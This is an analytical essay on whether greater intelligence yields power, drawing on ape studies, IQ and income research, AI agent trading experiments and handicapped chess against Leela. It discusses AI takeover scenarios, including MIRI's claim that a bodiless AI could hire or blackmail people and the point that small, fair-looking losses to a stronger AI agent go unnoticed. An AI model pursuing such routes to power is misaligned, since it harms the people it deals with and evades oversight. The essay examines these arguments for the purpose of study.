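Herrmann and colleagues compared children with chimpanzees and found that the children were no better on physical tasks overall but much better at learning from others. They conclude that humans evolved special social skills for acquiring culture, and that children use these skills to build their other abilities.

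The result for learning by watching is striking, but the tie on physical tasks is weaker evidence. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental development ahead of them, so the experiment does not show that human adults reason no better than apes. The children also did better than the chimpanzees on the three causal tasks that did not require handling a tool. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, which would fit Pinker's view.

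The tasks may also miss real differences in reasoning between species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 13 macaques and 5 baboons, whose results were largely comparable to the apes'. The chimpanzees beat the macaques only in spatial understanding and tool use. *The lemur baseline* found no differences between lemurs, monkeys and apes on the social tasks. Schmitt and colleagues point out that the tasks' designers aimed them at human skills.

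Later experiments weakened the claim that only humans can learn from others what they could not discover alone. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all, a box that released food. To get the food, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, insert the ball and push the drawer back. None succeeded in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each group, and 14 others learned the skill after watching. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) found that even bumblebees could learn to open a two-step puzzle box from trained bees.

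In both experiments, however, humans supplied the original solution. The animals copied one skill, whereas Inuit clothing and hunting combine many discoveries made over generations. A modest difference in how reliably animals copy could still explain a large difference in how much knowledge they accumulate. In the model above, passing on 99% of knowledge instead of 90% makes the eventual total ten times as large.

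### The long wait for power

The timing of human success also counts against an explanation based on inborn intelligence alone. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, dates *Homo sapiens* to about 300,000 years ago and the first signs of modern behaviour, such as symbolic thought, to about 77,000 years ago. The human population has grown more than ten-thousandfold, from perhaps a few hundred thousand 70,000 years ago to more than eight billion now, and nobody thinks that individual brains improved nearly as much.

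Slow accumulation of knowledge would produce a long wait like this. In the invented model, a species that passes on 99.9% of its knowledge takes about 700 generations, or 17,000 years, to reach half of its eventual total. Real accumulation can also speed up, because better tools support more people, who make more discoveries. But a late improvement in language or reasoning could have caused part of the delay, and bones and stone tools would not clearly show it. The extinctions that Pinker cites suggest that people had power over large animals long before they had farms or writing.

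Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain* describes how the anthropologist Charles Perreault used range maps for nearly 6,000 mammal species to relate the area a group of mammals occupies to how much it has evolved. He estimated that a typical mammal group would have needed 88 million years, and would have split into about 2,200 species, to cover the area that humans reached in under 300,000 years. Perreault credits culture. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution, agrees that it was probably a key factor but says that cooperation, language, individual intellect or a mixture could be responsible. The calculation shows that something other than ordinary genetic adaptation was at work, which is common to both accounts.

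Klotz doubts that general intelligence is a good survival strategy at all, since horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million years without it. This is a fair point about survival, but survival is different from power, since horseshoe crabs have no control over what people do to them.

### Grace's Stone Age genius

Grace uses a thought experiment to apply the cultural account to AI. Alice is a genius living in the Stone Age, and Bob is an average person in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order furniture, electronics, information and drinks from across the ocean. Much of what Bob enjoys was produced by the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. Bob also benefits from banks, instant messaging and the internet, which let huge numbers of people work together.

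Grace infers that human-level intelligence achieves almost nothing by itself, so an AI only as intelligent as a person would need something like Bob's connection to society. Even with that connection, an AI twice as intelligent as anyone else would not have technology twice as good, because one individual adds very little to the total stock of technology. It would instead earn a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy.

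Her example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It needed about 100,000 people for several years, even with John von Neumann's help. People who expect a mind somewhat smarter than a person to produce even better weapons alone are, in her words, "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand". If the project took three years, it used 300,000 person-years of work, and a mind working ten times as fast as a person would need 30,000 years to do as much.

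This is a good reason not to draw conclusions about humanity from comparing one machine with one person. But the factor of 100,000 applies to work that many people can share. Grace mentions an exception. If the best mathematicians can solve problems up to difficulty 9, adding more of them may never solve a problem of difficulty 10, so an AI slightly better than the best person would surpass the whole profession. The open problems that AI systems solved in 2026 fit this description. Most of the work on the bomb did not, since it included building and running enormous factories, which thinking cannot replace.

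The inference also concerns a mind *somewhat* smarter than a person. Ten copies of a machine that thought at 10,000 times human speed would match the thinking of 100,000 people, but they would still need someone to build factories.

### Why the cultural account may favour AI

Alice's problem was that she had nothing to learn from. A modern AI system begins with much of what people have written, so in this respect it starts where Bob did. Some human knowledge is lost when old people die before teaching it, but a copy of a trained system keeps everything the original learned, so *s* in the model above would be close to 1.

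*Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that humans gained their advantage by becoming just intelligent enough for complex language, which let them combine their discoveries. An AI would be more intelligent than humans but would not have this advantage over them, since both have language. However, the ability to copy a trained mind may give AIs a similar advantage. A surgeon can describe an operation to a student, but the student still needs years of practice. A copy of a machine that had mastered the operation would have the skill immediately.

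Boyd and colleagues' own models also show that copying alone brings a population no lasting benefit. Imitators avoid the effort of working things out, so at first they do better than people who learn for themselves, and imitation spreads. As it spreads, more people copy other imitators, and more of what they copy is out of date. Imitation stops spreading when the effort it saves no longer outweighs the harm from outdated information, and the population is then no better off than if nobody had copied. Culture helps only if it also improves what people know, for example when they build on earlier discoveries or copy the most successful people. Machines would likewise have to make or recognise improvements to get ahead of the people they learned from.

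Much human knowledge is also missing from the written record. Grace notes that people pick up habits and customs by living among others, and that a factory incorporates its designers' work, which even its owner may be unable to explain. The books in Franklin's library did not enable his crew to feed themselves, and the Polar Inuit could not rebuild a kayak from memory. An AI could learn such things as Amundsen did, by working alongside people who know them, but only if those people let it. Grace's best guess is that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, but she adds that their power would still depend on the positions and rights society gave them.

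### What the comparison with gorillas supports

If Pinker is right, the comparison supports premise 3. Better reasoning let people defeat stronger animals, and a machine that reasoned better than people might find ways around human defences. But the animals lost because their defences evolved too slowly, whereas humans can study a new threat and respond within days or years. The comparison would carry over to a conflict between humans and a machine only if the machine invented new methods so quickly that human responses nearly always came too late.

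If Boyd and colleagues are right, the comparison with gorillas is much weaker evidence about the power of a single brilliant mind. Gorillas never had access to human knowledge, but people and machines would start with much of the same knowledge, and people could use whatever machines sold or published. Grace expects AI systems to sell most of their intellectual work, as people do, instead of keeping it to themselves. Humans would be in the gorillas' position only if machines accumulated knowledge that people could not obtain, or could not understand in time to use.

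Carlsmith points out another difference that holds under both accounts. Chimpanzees and gorillas had no chance to steer the evolution of humans, but people can shape many parts of how they build AI systems and how much power they give them. This does not settle whether they will do so well enough.

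## Whether smarter people and smarter AI agents end up with more

People in one country share most of the same technology, laws and knowledge, so comparing them avoids many of the problems with comparing species. If intelligence reliably brought resources, the smartest people in a country would own and run far more of it than other people. Researchers can check this in the Nordic countries, where for decades the armed forces gave intelligence tests to most young men and the tax authorities recorded what they later earned.

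### Income and wealth

Grace doubts that smarter people and smarter AI agents end up with more. Grace cites a figure for the United States, where a person with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than a person of average IQ. That range is 30 times the difference that Jay Zagorsky, a researcher at Ohio State University, found for a single IQ point. Each extra point went with $202 to $616 more income a year, according to the university's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007). Zagorsky used a survey of 7,403 Americans, most of them in their forties, who had all taken a military aptitude test that researchers often use to measure intelligence.

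Zagorsky found no strong link between IQ and wealth. People of below-average intelligence had about as much wealth as smarter people in similar circumstances, and he suspects that smarter people save less of their income. A high IQ did not keep people out of financial trouble either. The share who had maxed out a credit card peaked at 12.1% among people with an IQ of 90, fell to 5.4% at 115 and then rose again.

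Zagorsky concluded that IQ "has really no relationship to your wealth", which is probably too strong. If "similar circumstances" include education or income, the comparison leaves out much of what intelligence brings, because it helps people get both. Swedish tax records also suggest a different answer. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, matched the test scores of more than a million men, taken at about 18, with their incomes at ages 30 to 56. A man who scored one standard deviation (15 IQ points) higher earned about 20% more from work. His income from capital, such as interest, dividends and profits on sales of property, was about 75% higher. (Bastani and colleagues give this as 60%, but their coefficient is a difference in logarithms, and it converts to 75%.)

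Some of this comes from family background. When Bastani and colleagues compared brothers, the gains fell to about 15% for earnings and 40% for capital income. But smarter men also earned slightly better returns on their assets. On listed shares, one standard deviation of ability was associated with an extra 0.83 percentage points a year. An investor who kept that edge for 30 years would end up about a quarter richer than one who started with the same sum but didn't have it.

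Intelligence therefore helps people get resources, which is consistent with premise 3, but it doesn't explain most of the differences in what people have. In the Swedish data, test scores account for about 5% of the variation in either kind of income.

### The highest earners

In a study of 59,000 Swedish men, the highest earners did not have the highest average cognitive ability. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) report in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* that average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the next 2% or 3% (Linköping University, 2023). If the largest fortunes had gone to the cleverest people, a weak link across the whole population would matter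 less to the argument from intelligence to power. Bol told the University of Amsterdam (2023) that luck and the social environment a person is born into probably play a major role at the top.

The economist Marko Terviö repeated the analysis with Finnish data and got a different result. In both countries, average ability hardly changes across the lowest-paid 40% of men and then rises. In Finland, however, it keeps rising all the way up the earnings scale, and rises fastest at the very top. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) reports that 29% of the top 1% of earners were in the highest of the test's nine score bands. Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg then found almost the same pattern in Norway. Their data cover more than 350,000 men in each country, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024).

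Nobody has explained why Sweden looks different. Terviö suggests that business owners may report some of their earnings as capital income, which could affect the two countries' figures differently, or that some future top earners in Sweden didn't try hard on the test. He finds neither explanation fully convincing. Because two large studies disagree with one smaller one, the plateau is probably a peculiarity of Sweden or its data rather than a general law.

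The results from the three countries differ only on whether the top 1% of earners are cleverer than the rest of the top 10%. In all three, the best-paid men are clever on average but mostly not exceptional. Bratsberg and colleagues put the top 1% about one standard deviation above men on middle incomes, which is close to the Swedish plateau, and about one man in six scores that high.

Even a real plateau would not show that extra ability stops raising income, because the average ability of rich people is a different quantity from the average income of able people. The invented numbers below describe 1,000 people, 100 of whom are very able.

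| | Ordinary pay | High pay | Very high pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very able people | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 80 | 20 |
| Share who are very able | 6% | 33% | 33% |

In this example, the share of very able people levels off at 33%, just as in the Swedish data. Yet a very able person has a 10% chance of very high pay, compared with about 2% for anyone else. One in five high earners from each group moves up to very high pay, and luck alone decides which ones. Very able people still do better because more of them reach high pay in the first place.

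To find out whether more ability stops helping at some point, researchers have to start with people's ability and look at their later outcomes. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* did this with 48,558 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, and found no threshold, at the popularly cited 100 or 120 or anywhere else, above which a higher IQ stops mattering. In Finland, too, earnings rise with test scores along the whole scale. Terviö also cites research by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which about 7% of Finnish men who got the top score on a visual reasoning test held patents, compared with less than 1% of men below the middle score.

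### Chief executives and politicians

Chief executives have both high pay and command over other people. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer compared 26,000 of them with the rest of 1.3 million Swedish men. They used the cognitive test, each man's height, and a psychologist's rating, from an interview at 18, of traits such as persistence, maturity and emotional stability.

The median chief executive of a company with at least $1.3 billion in assets was in the top 17% for cognitive ability (an IQ of about 114), the top 5% for the three traits combined, and the top 0.1% for income. The psychologist's rating predicted who would become a chief executive better than the cognitive test did. Founders scored slightly lower on the traits than chief executives of companies that no family controlled.

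More than 100 times as many managers had a better combination of traits than this median chief executive but never ran a large company during the seven years of the study. Most of them could not have got the job, however able they were, because each company has only one chief executive. The three traits explain only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies receive. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits may be necessary for reaching the top but are not sufficient.

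Much of the remaining reward seems to come from the position a person holds. Böhm found in *Since You're So Rich, You Must* that wages in Swedish finance had surged over several decades. Workers earned more because they were in that industry, since they had become no more talented, either on average or at the top.

Politicians also score above average. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2016) found that the roughly 53,000 elected politicians in Sweden's registers were significantly smarter than the population and better at leading groups. Grace describes elected representatives' scores as a slightly shifted curve that overlaps a lot with their voters' scores. Politicians get their power from voters, who can prefer someone they trust to someone cleverer.

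Grace adds some looser observations. Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on an IQ test, is not a major force in the world. People who produce brilliant intellectual work don't obviously run their personal lives much better than anyone else. Many people who become rich and famous through cleverness, such as comedians and songwriters, do it by displaying that cleverness to an audience. Scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions about the world, less often become very rich. Grace argues that if intelligence were so useful for strategy, using it that way should pay at least as well as displaying it.

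The point about Mensa is weak, because people join for the company and the puzzles, and many clever people never apply. The point about comedians is better, but Grace sees the likely answer, which is that entertainment pays its few winners enormously, whatever makes them good at it, because a song can reach a billion listeners at almost no extra cost.

### Rich nations and high scores

The economist Garett Jones argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that studies of individuals miss most of what intelligence does. He estimates that a person whose IQ is 30 points higher than another's earns only about 30% more, while a country whose average IQ is 30 points higher has average wages about 700% higher.

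Jones attributes the difference to spillovers, the benefits that one person's ability brings to others. He reviewed experiments at American universities with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average SAT score. Jones also expects higher-scoring populations to save more and choose better policies. In work where one mistake ruins the whole product, a careful worker is worth far more among other careful workers.

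The national figures are much less reliable than the Nordic ones. The best-known set comes from the psychologist Richard Lynn, who relied on small or unrepresentative samples for many countries, some of them decades old. Lynn put the average for sub-Saharan Africa below 70, while a 2010 systematic review by the psychologist Jelte Wicherts and colleagues put it at about 82. An error of 12 points is large when each point is supposed to go with 7% more income. Jones also uses international school tests, which are better, but both measures have a second problem. Rich countries have better food, health care and schools, all of which raise test scores, so wealth must explain some of the link between scores and income.

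Even if better data eliminated most of the 700%, Jones's idea would still matter. Spillovers raise everyone's income, including less able people's, so they make a society richer without giving its cleverest members power over the rest. Ordinary studies of wages would miss this benefit. A population of intelligent machines might cooperate just as productively, but whether humans shared in the gains would depend on whether the machines traded and worked with them.

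### From an IQ of 130 to an IQ of 3,000

Grace's figure of $202 to $616 a year per IQ point gives an advantage that seems implausibly small when extended to a mind of IQ 3,000. Such a mind would be 2,900 points above the mean. By this calculation, it would earn an extra $0.6 million to $1.8 million a year, about as much as a successful lawyer, and would be no threat to anyone.

Economists usually model income as rising by a percentage with each IQ point, and on that assumption the same evidence supports a very different forecast. The table starts from an invented average income of $50,000. In the first row, income rises by $616 for every point. In the second, it rises by 20% for every 15 points, as in the Swedish figures for earnings. In the third, the gains shrink steadily and can never exceed $40,000 in total.

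| Assumed relationship | Income at IQ 130 | Income at IQ 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $68,500 | $1.8 million |
| Constant percentage | $72,000 | about $100 million trillion |
| Levelling off | $68,000 | $90,000 |

The three forecasts differ by only $4,000 at an IQ of 130, too little for any survey of people to distinguish them reliably. At 3,000, the second forecast is about a million times the world's annual output, so that relationship must break down somewhere below that IQ. The third gives the mind a lower income than many dentists have. The human data don't favour any of these forecasts over the others, so neither the straight line nor the exponential can show whether people are right to worry about superintelligence.

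Extrapolating from wages is also a mistake, because a wage pays for one person's time, and a person has only one body and about 16 waking hours a day. A machine could do 10,000 jobs at once, or trade on its own account instead. It could also earn nothing, if people owned it and kept the proceeds.

The 5% figure does not show that intelligence hardly matters, because the share of variation that a trait explains depends on how much people differ in it. Oxygen is essential to health but explains almost none of the variation in it, because nearly everyone breathes the same air. If all humans are close together on the full range of possible minds, intelligence could be decisive and still look minor in comparisons among humans.

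Grace anticipates this reply and denies that the human range is narrow. She puts the gap between the best and worst chess players at about 2,000 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, which leaves the weaker player almost no chance. By the estimates she found, an amateur is 400 to 2,800 points above someone who moves at random. Computers played at amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997. On this evidence, human players span much of the range from random play to the best human play. If skill overwhelmed every other advantage in life, its effects should therefore already be visible among people.

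This is a good argument against the claim that all humans are practically identical. But it compares the range of human ability with what lies below it, while the argument that intelligence brings power is about minds above that range. Differences between chess players also reflect years of practice, so they may exaggerate how much people differ in general ability.

Another limitation of the human data weakens the argument. People who score well on cognitive tests tend to have other advantages too. In the Swedish and Finnish data, cognitive scores have a correlation of about 0.4 with scores for personality and social skills, and Bastani and colleagues found that personality and social skills mattered about as much for earnings as cognitive ability. Clever people also have more successful parents, on average. Part of the apparent return to intelligence therefore comes from persistence, charm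 or family. A machine might reason brilliantly but lack these other advantages, including people's trust and financial help from relatives.

### AI agents that bargain and trade

Experiments with AI agents avoid some of these problems, because researchers can give a stronger and a weaker model the same starting position. In December 2025 Anthropic tried this with a market for second-hand goods among 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. AI agents, each with $100 to spend, then advertised the goods, haggled and made deals with no human involvement.

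Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes four parallel versions of this market. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The employees did not know that the agents ran on different models. Employees exchanged real goods in only one of the all-Opus markets, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

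Opus, the stronger model, did better than Haiku in most ways that Anthropic measured. Employees with Opus completed about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are about 13% and 12% of the average price, which was about $20. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Opus's items were also about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but that difference could be chance.

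Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions. It notes that two other studies from 2025 differ on this. Zhu and colleagues also found that a model's size affects how well it negotiates, but Imas, Lee and Misra found that people's instructions and backgrounds affect how their agents perform.

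This is direct evidence for premise 3, on a small scale. The deals were also voluntary, which limited how much the stronger side could take. Suppose a seller would accept $10 for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to $30. Even the best possible negotiator can gain at most $20 from that sale, because the other side would walk away from a worse deal. To gain more, the negotiator would have to find more trades or mislead the other side about what the lamp is worth.

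Small margins can still compound. A weaker agent that buys and resells goods at $20 each breaks even. With the advantages in Anthropic's experiment, a stronger agent would buy them at $17.55 and sell them at $22.68, a gain of 29%. If it reinvested everything, it would have about 13 times its starting money after ten rounds. In practice it would run out of good bargains, and some of its trading partners would get stronger agents too.

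Financial markets are a harder test, because a trader faces everyone else in the market at once. In October 2025, the research company Nof1 started a contest called Alpha Arena, in which six leading models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money. After about two and a half weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max was up about 22% and a DeepSeek model about 5%. The other four had lost between 31% and 63%. OpenAI's GPT-5 came last, though it ranked above both profitable models on most general tests of ability. Results from two and a half weeks of trading with borrowed money mostly reflect luck, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model trades best. But the losses suggest that general ability in 2025 did not yet give models an edge over other traders.

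In Anthropic's market, the employees with the weaker agent did not seem to notice that they were doing worse. Anthropic showed employees the results of all four versions, without naming the models, and asked them to rank the outcomes. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. On a scale where 4 meant perfectly fair to both sides, employees rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06.

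These were volunteers from one company trading things like ping-pong balls, and few people would investigate a $2.68 shortfall. A firm that lost 13% on every contract would have more reason to look into it. But the volunteers could compare their own results under both models side by side, which people in ordinary markets can't do. How much power a machine could gain depends partly on how early humans notice it gaining, and a steady run of slightly bad deals that each look fair would be hard to spot.

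## How large a material disadvantage skill can overcome

Premise 5 is that a machine's advantage would outweigh what humans start with, such as numbers, property, law and weapons. Testing this requires contests in which the more able side starts with less and the other side tries to stop it. Markets where every deal is voluntary don't qualify, because nobody has to overcome an opponent.

### Cats, emus and rats

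In a 2016 talk on superintelligence, Cegłowski gave examples of intelligent beings struggling to control simpler ones. Stephen Hawking could not have got an unwilling cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats. Albert Einstein might have managed it, but only by force, and the cat would have had a fair chance of resisting. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to wipe out emus that were damaging farms, but the birds scattered and escaped. Cegłowski argues that an AI would start in Hawking's position because it would be on a server and have to talk people into doing things.

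MIRI's 2017 *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* argues that an AI would need only an internet connection to trade shares, rent computers and hire staff. It could pay someone to put a cat in a carrier. People are also easier to influence than cats, because they act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so a text message can persuade, hire or blackmail them. As for the emus, MIRI argues that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control.

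MIRI is right that a mind without a body can still act through people, but language also helps the people that mind is trying to influence. Someone who gets a strange job offer can ask a colleague about it or call the police, unlike a cat, which cannot ask other cats where the carrier goes.

The emus are weak evidence for either side. Cegłowski tells the story as a joke, and the actual force in 1932 was an officer and two soldiers with two machine guns. In 1934, farmers claimed more than 50,000 bounties for dead emus in six months. The emus survived mostly because nobody cared enough to spend more on killing them. MIRI's rat example is also awkward, since rats still live in every large city after centuries of improvements in how people kill them. MIRI thinks people could probably exterminate rats with an engineered disease if people weren't worried about side effects. None of these cases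 shows how large a disadvantage a given amount of intelligence can overcome.

### How chess players measure skill

Chess players can measure this, because they have a numerical scale of skill and a traditional way of handicapping the stronger side. The scale is the Elo rating. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

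A win counts as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0. Equal players have an expected score of 0.5. A rating lead of 200 points raises it to 0.76 and a lead of 400 points to 0.91, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. After each game, a player's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is the actual score, *E* is the expected score and *K* sets the size of the change. If *K* is 20, a player with an expected score of 0.76 gains about 5 points for a win and drops about 15 for a loss.

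This formula uses only the differences between ratings, so ratings do not show an improvement that all players share. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, compared games from before and after 2020, when much stronger chess programs became freely available. Draws, which are more common among strong players, rose from about 24% of games to 28%, but ratings barely changed. Judging by the draws, a player rated 2000 after the change was about as strong as a player rated 2144 before it. Likewise, a machine would gain no lead over people and institutions that improved as fast as it did.

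In chess played at piece odds, the stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces. Chess players traditionally value a pawn at 1 point, a knight or bishop at 3, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9, which makes a full set worth 39.

### An amateur against Stockfish

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, by the blogger titotal, uses piece odds to test the idea that a much smarter opponent always wins. The blogger's rating is about 1100, and that of the chess program Stockfish 14 is about 3549. On equal terms, the gap of 2,449 points gives titotal about one chance in 1.3 million of winning. The blogger thinks the real chance is even lower, and that a win would probably depend on stumbling on a bug.

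The table shows the results when Stockfish played without some of its pieces. The last column uses the Elo formula to estimate how many rating points each handicap was worth. For example, Stockfish's opponent scored 90% when Stockfish played without its queen. That score corresponds to a lead of about 380 points, so the queen was worth the 2,449-point gap between the players plus about 380 points.

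| Stockfish played without | titotal's results | Approximate win rate | Value of the handicap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its queen | 1 loss in 10 games | 90% | 2,830 |
| Both bishops | 2 wins in 4 games | 50% | 2,450 |
| One rook | First win after about 50 games | 2% | 1,770 |

titotal won by avoiding large mistakes and exchanging pieces whenever possible. Without its queen, Stockfish starts with 30 points of material against 39, so its opponent has 30% more. Once both sides have lost all their knights and bishops, the count is 18 against 27, and the opponent has 50% more. The position is also simpler, which leaves fewer chances to set traps. This strategy worked less well against a missing rook. A rook usually stays in its corner until late in the game, so titotal had to face Stockfish on nearly equal terms during the opening and had often lost the extra material by the time the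 rook could join in.

titotal concludes that there is always some disadvantage that intelligence cannot overcome. People sometimes argue that a superintelligence would find a winning plan whatever it started with, simply because it is so much smarter. The same reasoning would imply that Stockfish always beats an amateur without its queen, and it doesn't.

A handicap also matters less when the weaker player is too weak to use the extra material. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near master level but perhaps 50 to a typical eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. As a child, titotal regularly lost to a father who played without his queen.

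Ten games with a queen and four with the bishops are too few to give precise figures, but the larger problem with the experiment is that Stockfish chooses the moves that would work best against a perfect opponent. Against perfect play, a side without its queen loses whatever it does, so Stockfish is not much more likely to choose a move that would confuse an amateur than one that wouldn't. A strong human player in the same position would keep the game complicated and wait for a mistake.

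### Programs that exploit mistakes

Volunteers working with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, have built versions that try to draw mistakes from their opponents. They began with a setting called contempt, which makes Leela play as if its opponent were weaker, but it worked poorly with larger handicaps. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the standard networks sometimes played as though their missing bishops were still on the board. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that volunteers then trained networks for particular handicaps, and that these networks were much stronger than contempt alone. In training, these networks play a piece down against a network that imitates human players.

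Chess programs explore a tree of possible moves and replies, and the longer they search, the more they concentrate on the opponent's best reply. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) further improved Leela by changing this for the opponent's turns only. If the program has looked at a position five times, trying reply A three times and reply B twice, it keeps choosing A 60% of the time from then on, even if a deeper search shows that A loses a rook. The search therefore still allows for mistakes that look good at first glance, while exploring the program's own moves as deeply as before.

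Joshi tested both methods without a queen against the same opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary method, searching 200 times as many positions raised the program's win rate by only two percentage points, and searching more than 800 positions lowered it. The extra search mostly helped the program find good replies to its moves that its opponent would have missed. When the program had a realistic model of its opponent, it won more than three times as often with the same amount of search. An agent that starts with less can benefit more from knowing what mistakes its opponents make than from raw strength.

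Leela's results against people are far better than Stockfish's against titotal. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* includes a survey of blitz games from spring 2025, in which each player had only a few minutes. A person needed a blitz rating of 2767 on the website Lichess to break even against Leela without its queen when Leela played White, and 2607 when it played Black. titotal's blitz rating there was 1200. According to Marcogio9 (2024), before these programs existed, the best result by a computer playing grandmasters without one of its knights at one longer time limit was Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses.

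*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) describes three matches between Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best chess players in the world. Leela won 14 to 2 without a knight. It won 9.5 to 4.5 without a rook, even though Nakamura had the advantage of moving first in eight of the fourteen games. It drew the match without its queen, at an even faster time limit.

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat Leela over 30 blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, so he allowed them slightly more time. In more than 400 further games at the slower limit, only Jeffery Xiong, an elite grandmaster, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. Leela often blocked the position so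 that its opponent could not make progress without giving back material, and beating it took more than 70 moves on average.

### More time to think

Blitz favours the computer because people make simple mistakes when short of time. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, a discussion among chess programmers, Whittington (2026) objected that such fast games prove very little. Kaufman replied that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games.

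A match in Jerusalem in November 2025 gave a fairer test. Each human player had 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds per move, and could win prize money. Leela ran on a home computer, moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 opponents at once. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games in which Leela played without a rook. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166. That is a score of 71%, equivalent to a 155-point Elo lead and a performance rating of 2321.

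| Leela's handicap | Time per player | Opponents | Result for Leela | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Top grandmasters, average 2714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses | 2909 |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Jerusalem players, average 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses | 2321 |
| Two knights | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Jerusalem players | 1 win, 3 draws, 1 loss | 1743 |

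In a 60-move game, the Jerusalem players had about two hours each, compared with about five minutes in blitz. That is 24 times as long, or between four and five doublings, and Leela's performance without a rook was almost 600 points lower than in blitz. Each doubling of people's thinking time was therefore worth very roughly 130 points. The true figure is probably smaller, because most of the Jerusalem players were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often stronger than their ratings.

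Extra time helps the side with more material because that side already has a winning position and only has to avoid spoiling it. Even so, this was hard. In Jerusalem, everyone who beat Leela when it played without a rook scored at least 97% on Lichess's measure of accuracy, and some players who scored above 90% lost. Like titotal, the winners simplified the position.

From these games, Kaufman estimates that Leela playing without a rook would be evenly matched in a long match against an opponent rated about 2400, the level of an International Master. If Leela played without a knight instead, he estimates that an even match would take a strong grandmaster, rated about 2600. Leela can therefore start without a rook and still be favored to beat nearly everyone who plays chess, even when they have time to think. This result is much more impressive than titotal's, whose figures are best read as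 a lower limit on what skill can do.

Leela does lose at larger handicaps. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* collects online games that it played with handicaps as large as a queen and both rooks. In a comment on the data, a person who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess says they beat Leela when it lacked both bishops and both knights, after about ten attempts and 40 minutes. The online data probably overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder setting, and many copy its fast pace. With only a king, Leela could never win, because a lone king cannot give checkmate.

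In chess, then, skill seems able to overcome only a limited material disadvantage. How large a disadvantage it can overcome depends on the opponent. A perfect player with an extra knight would never lose. Leela wins because people make mistakes, and its designers keep finding better ways to provoke them. For premise 5, how many mistakes people and institutions make under pressure may matter as much as the resources they hold.

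### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

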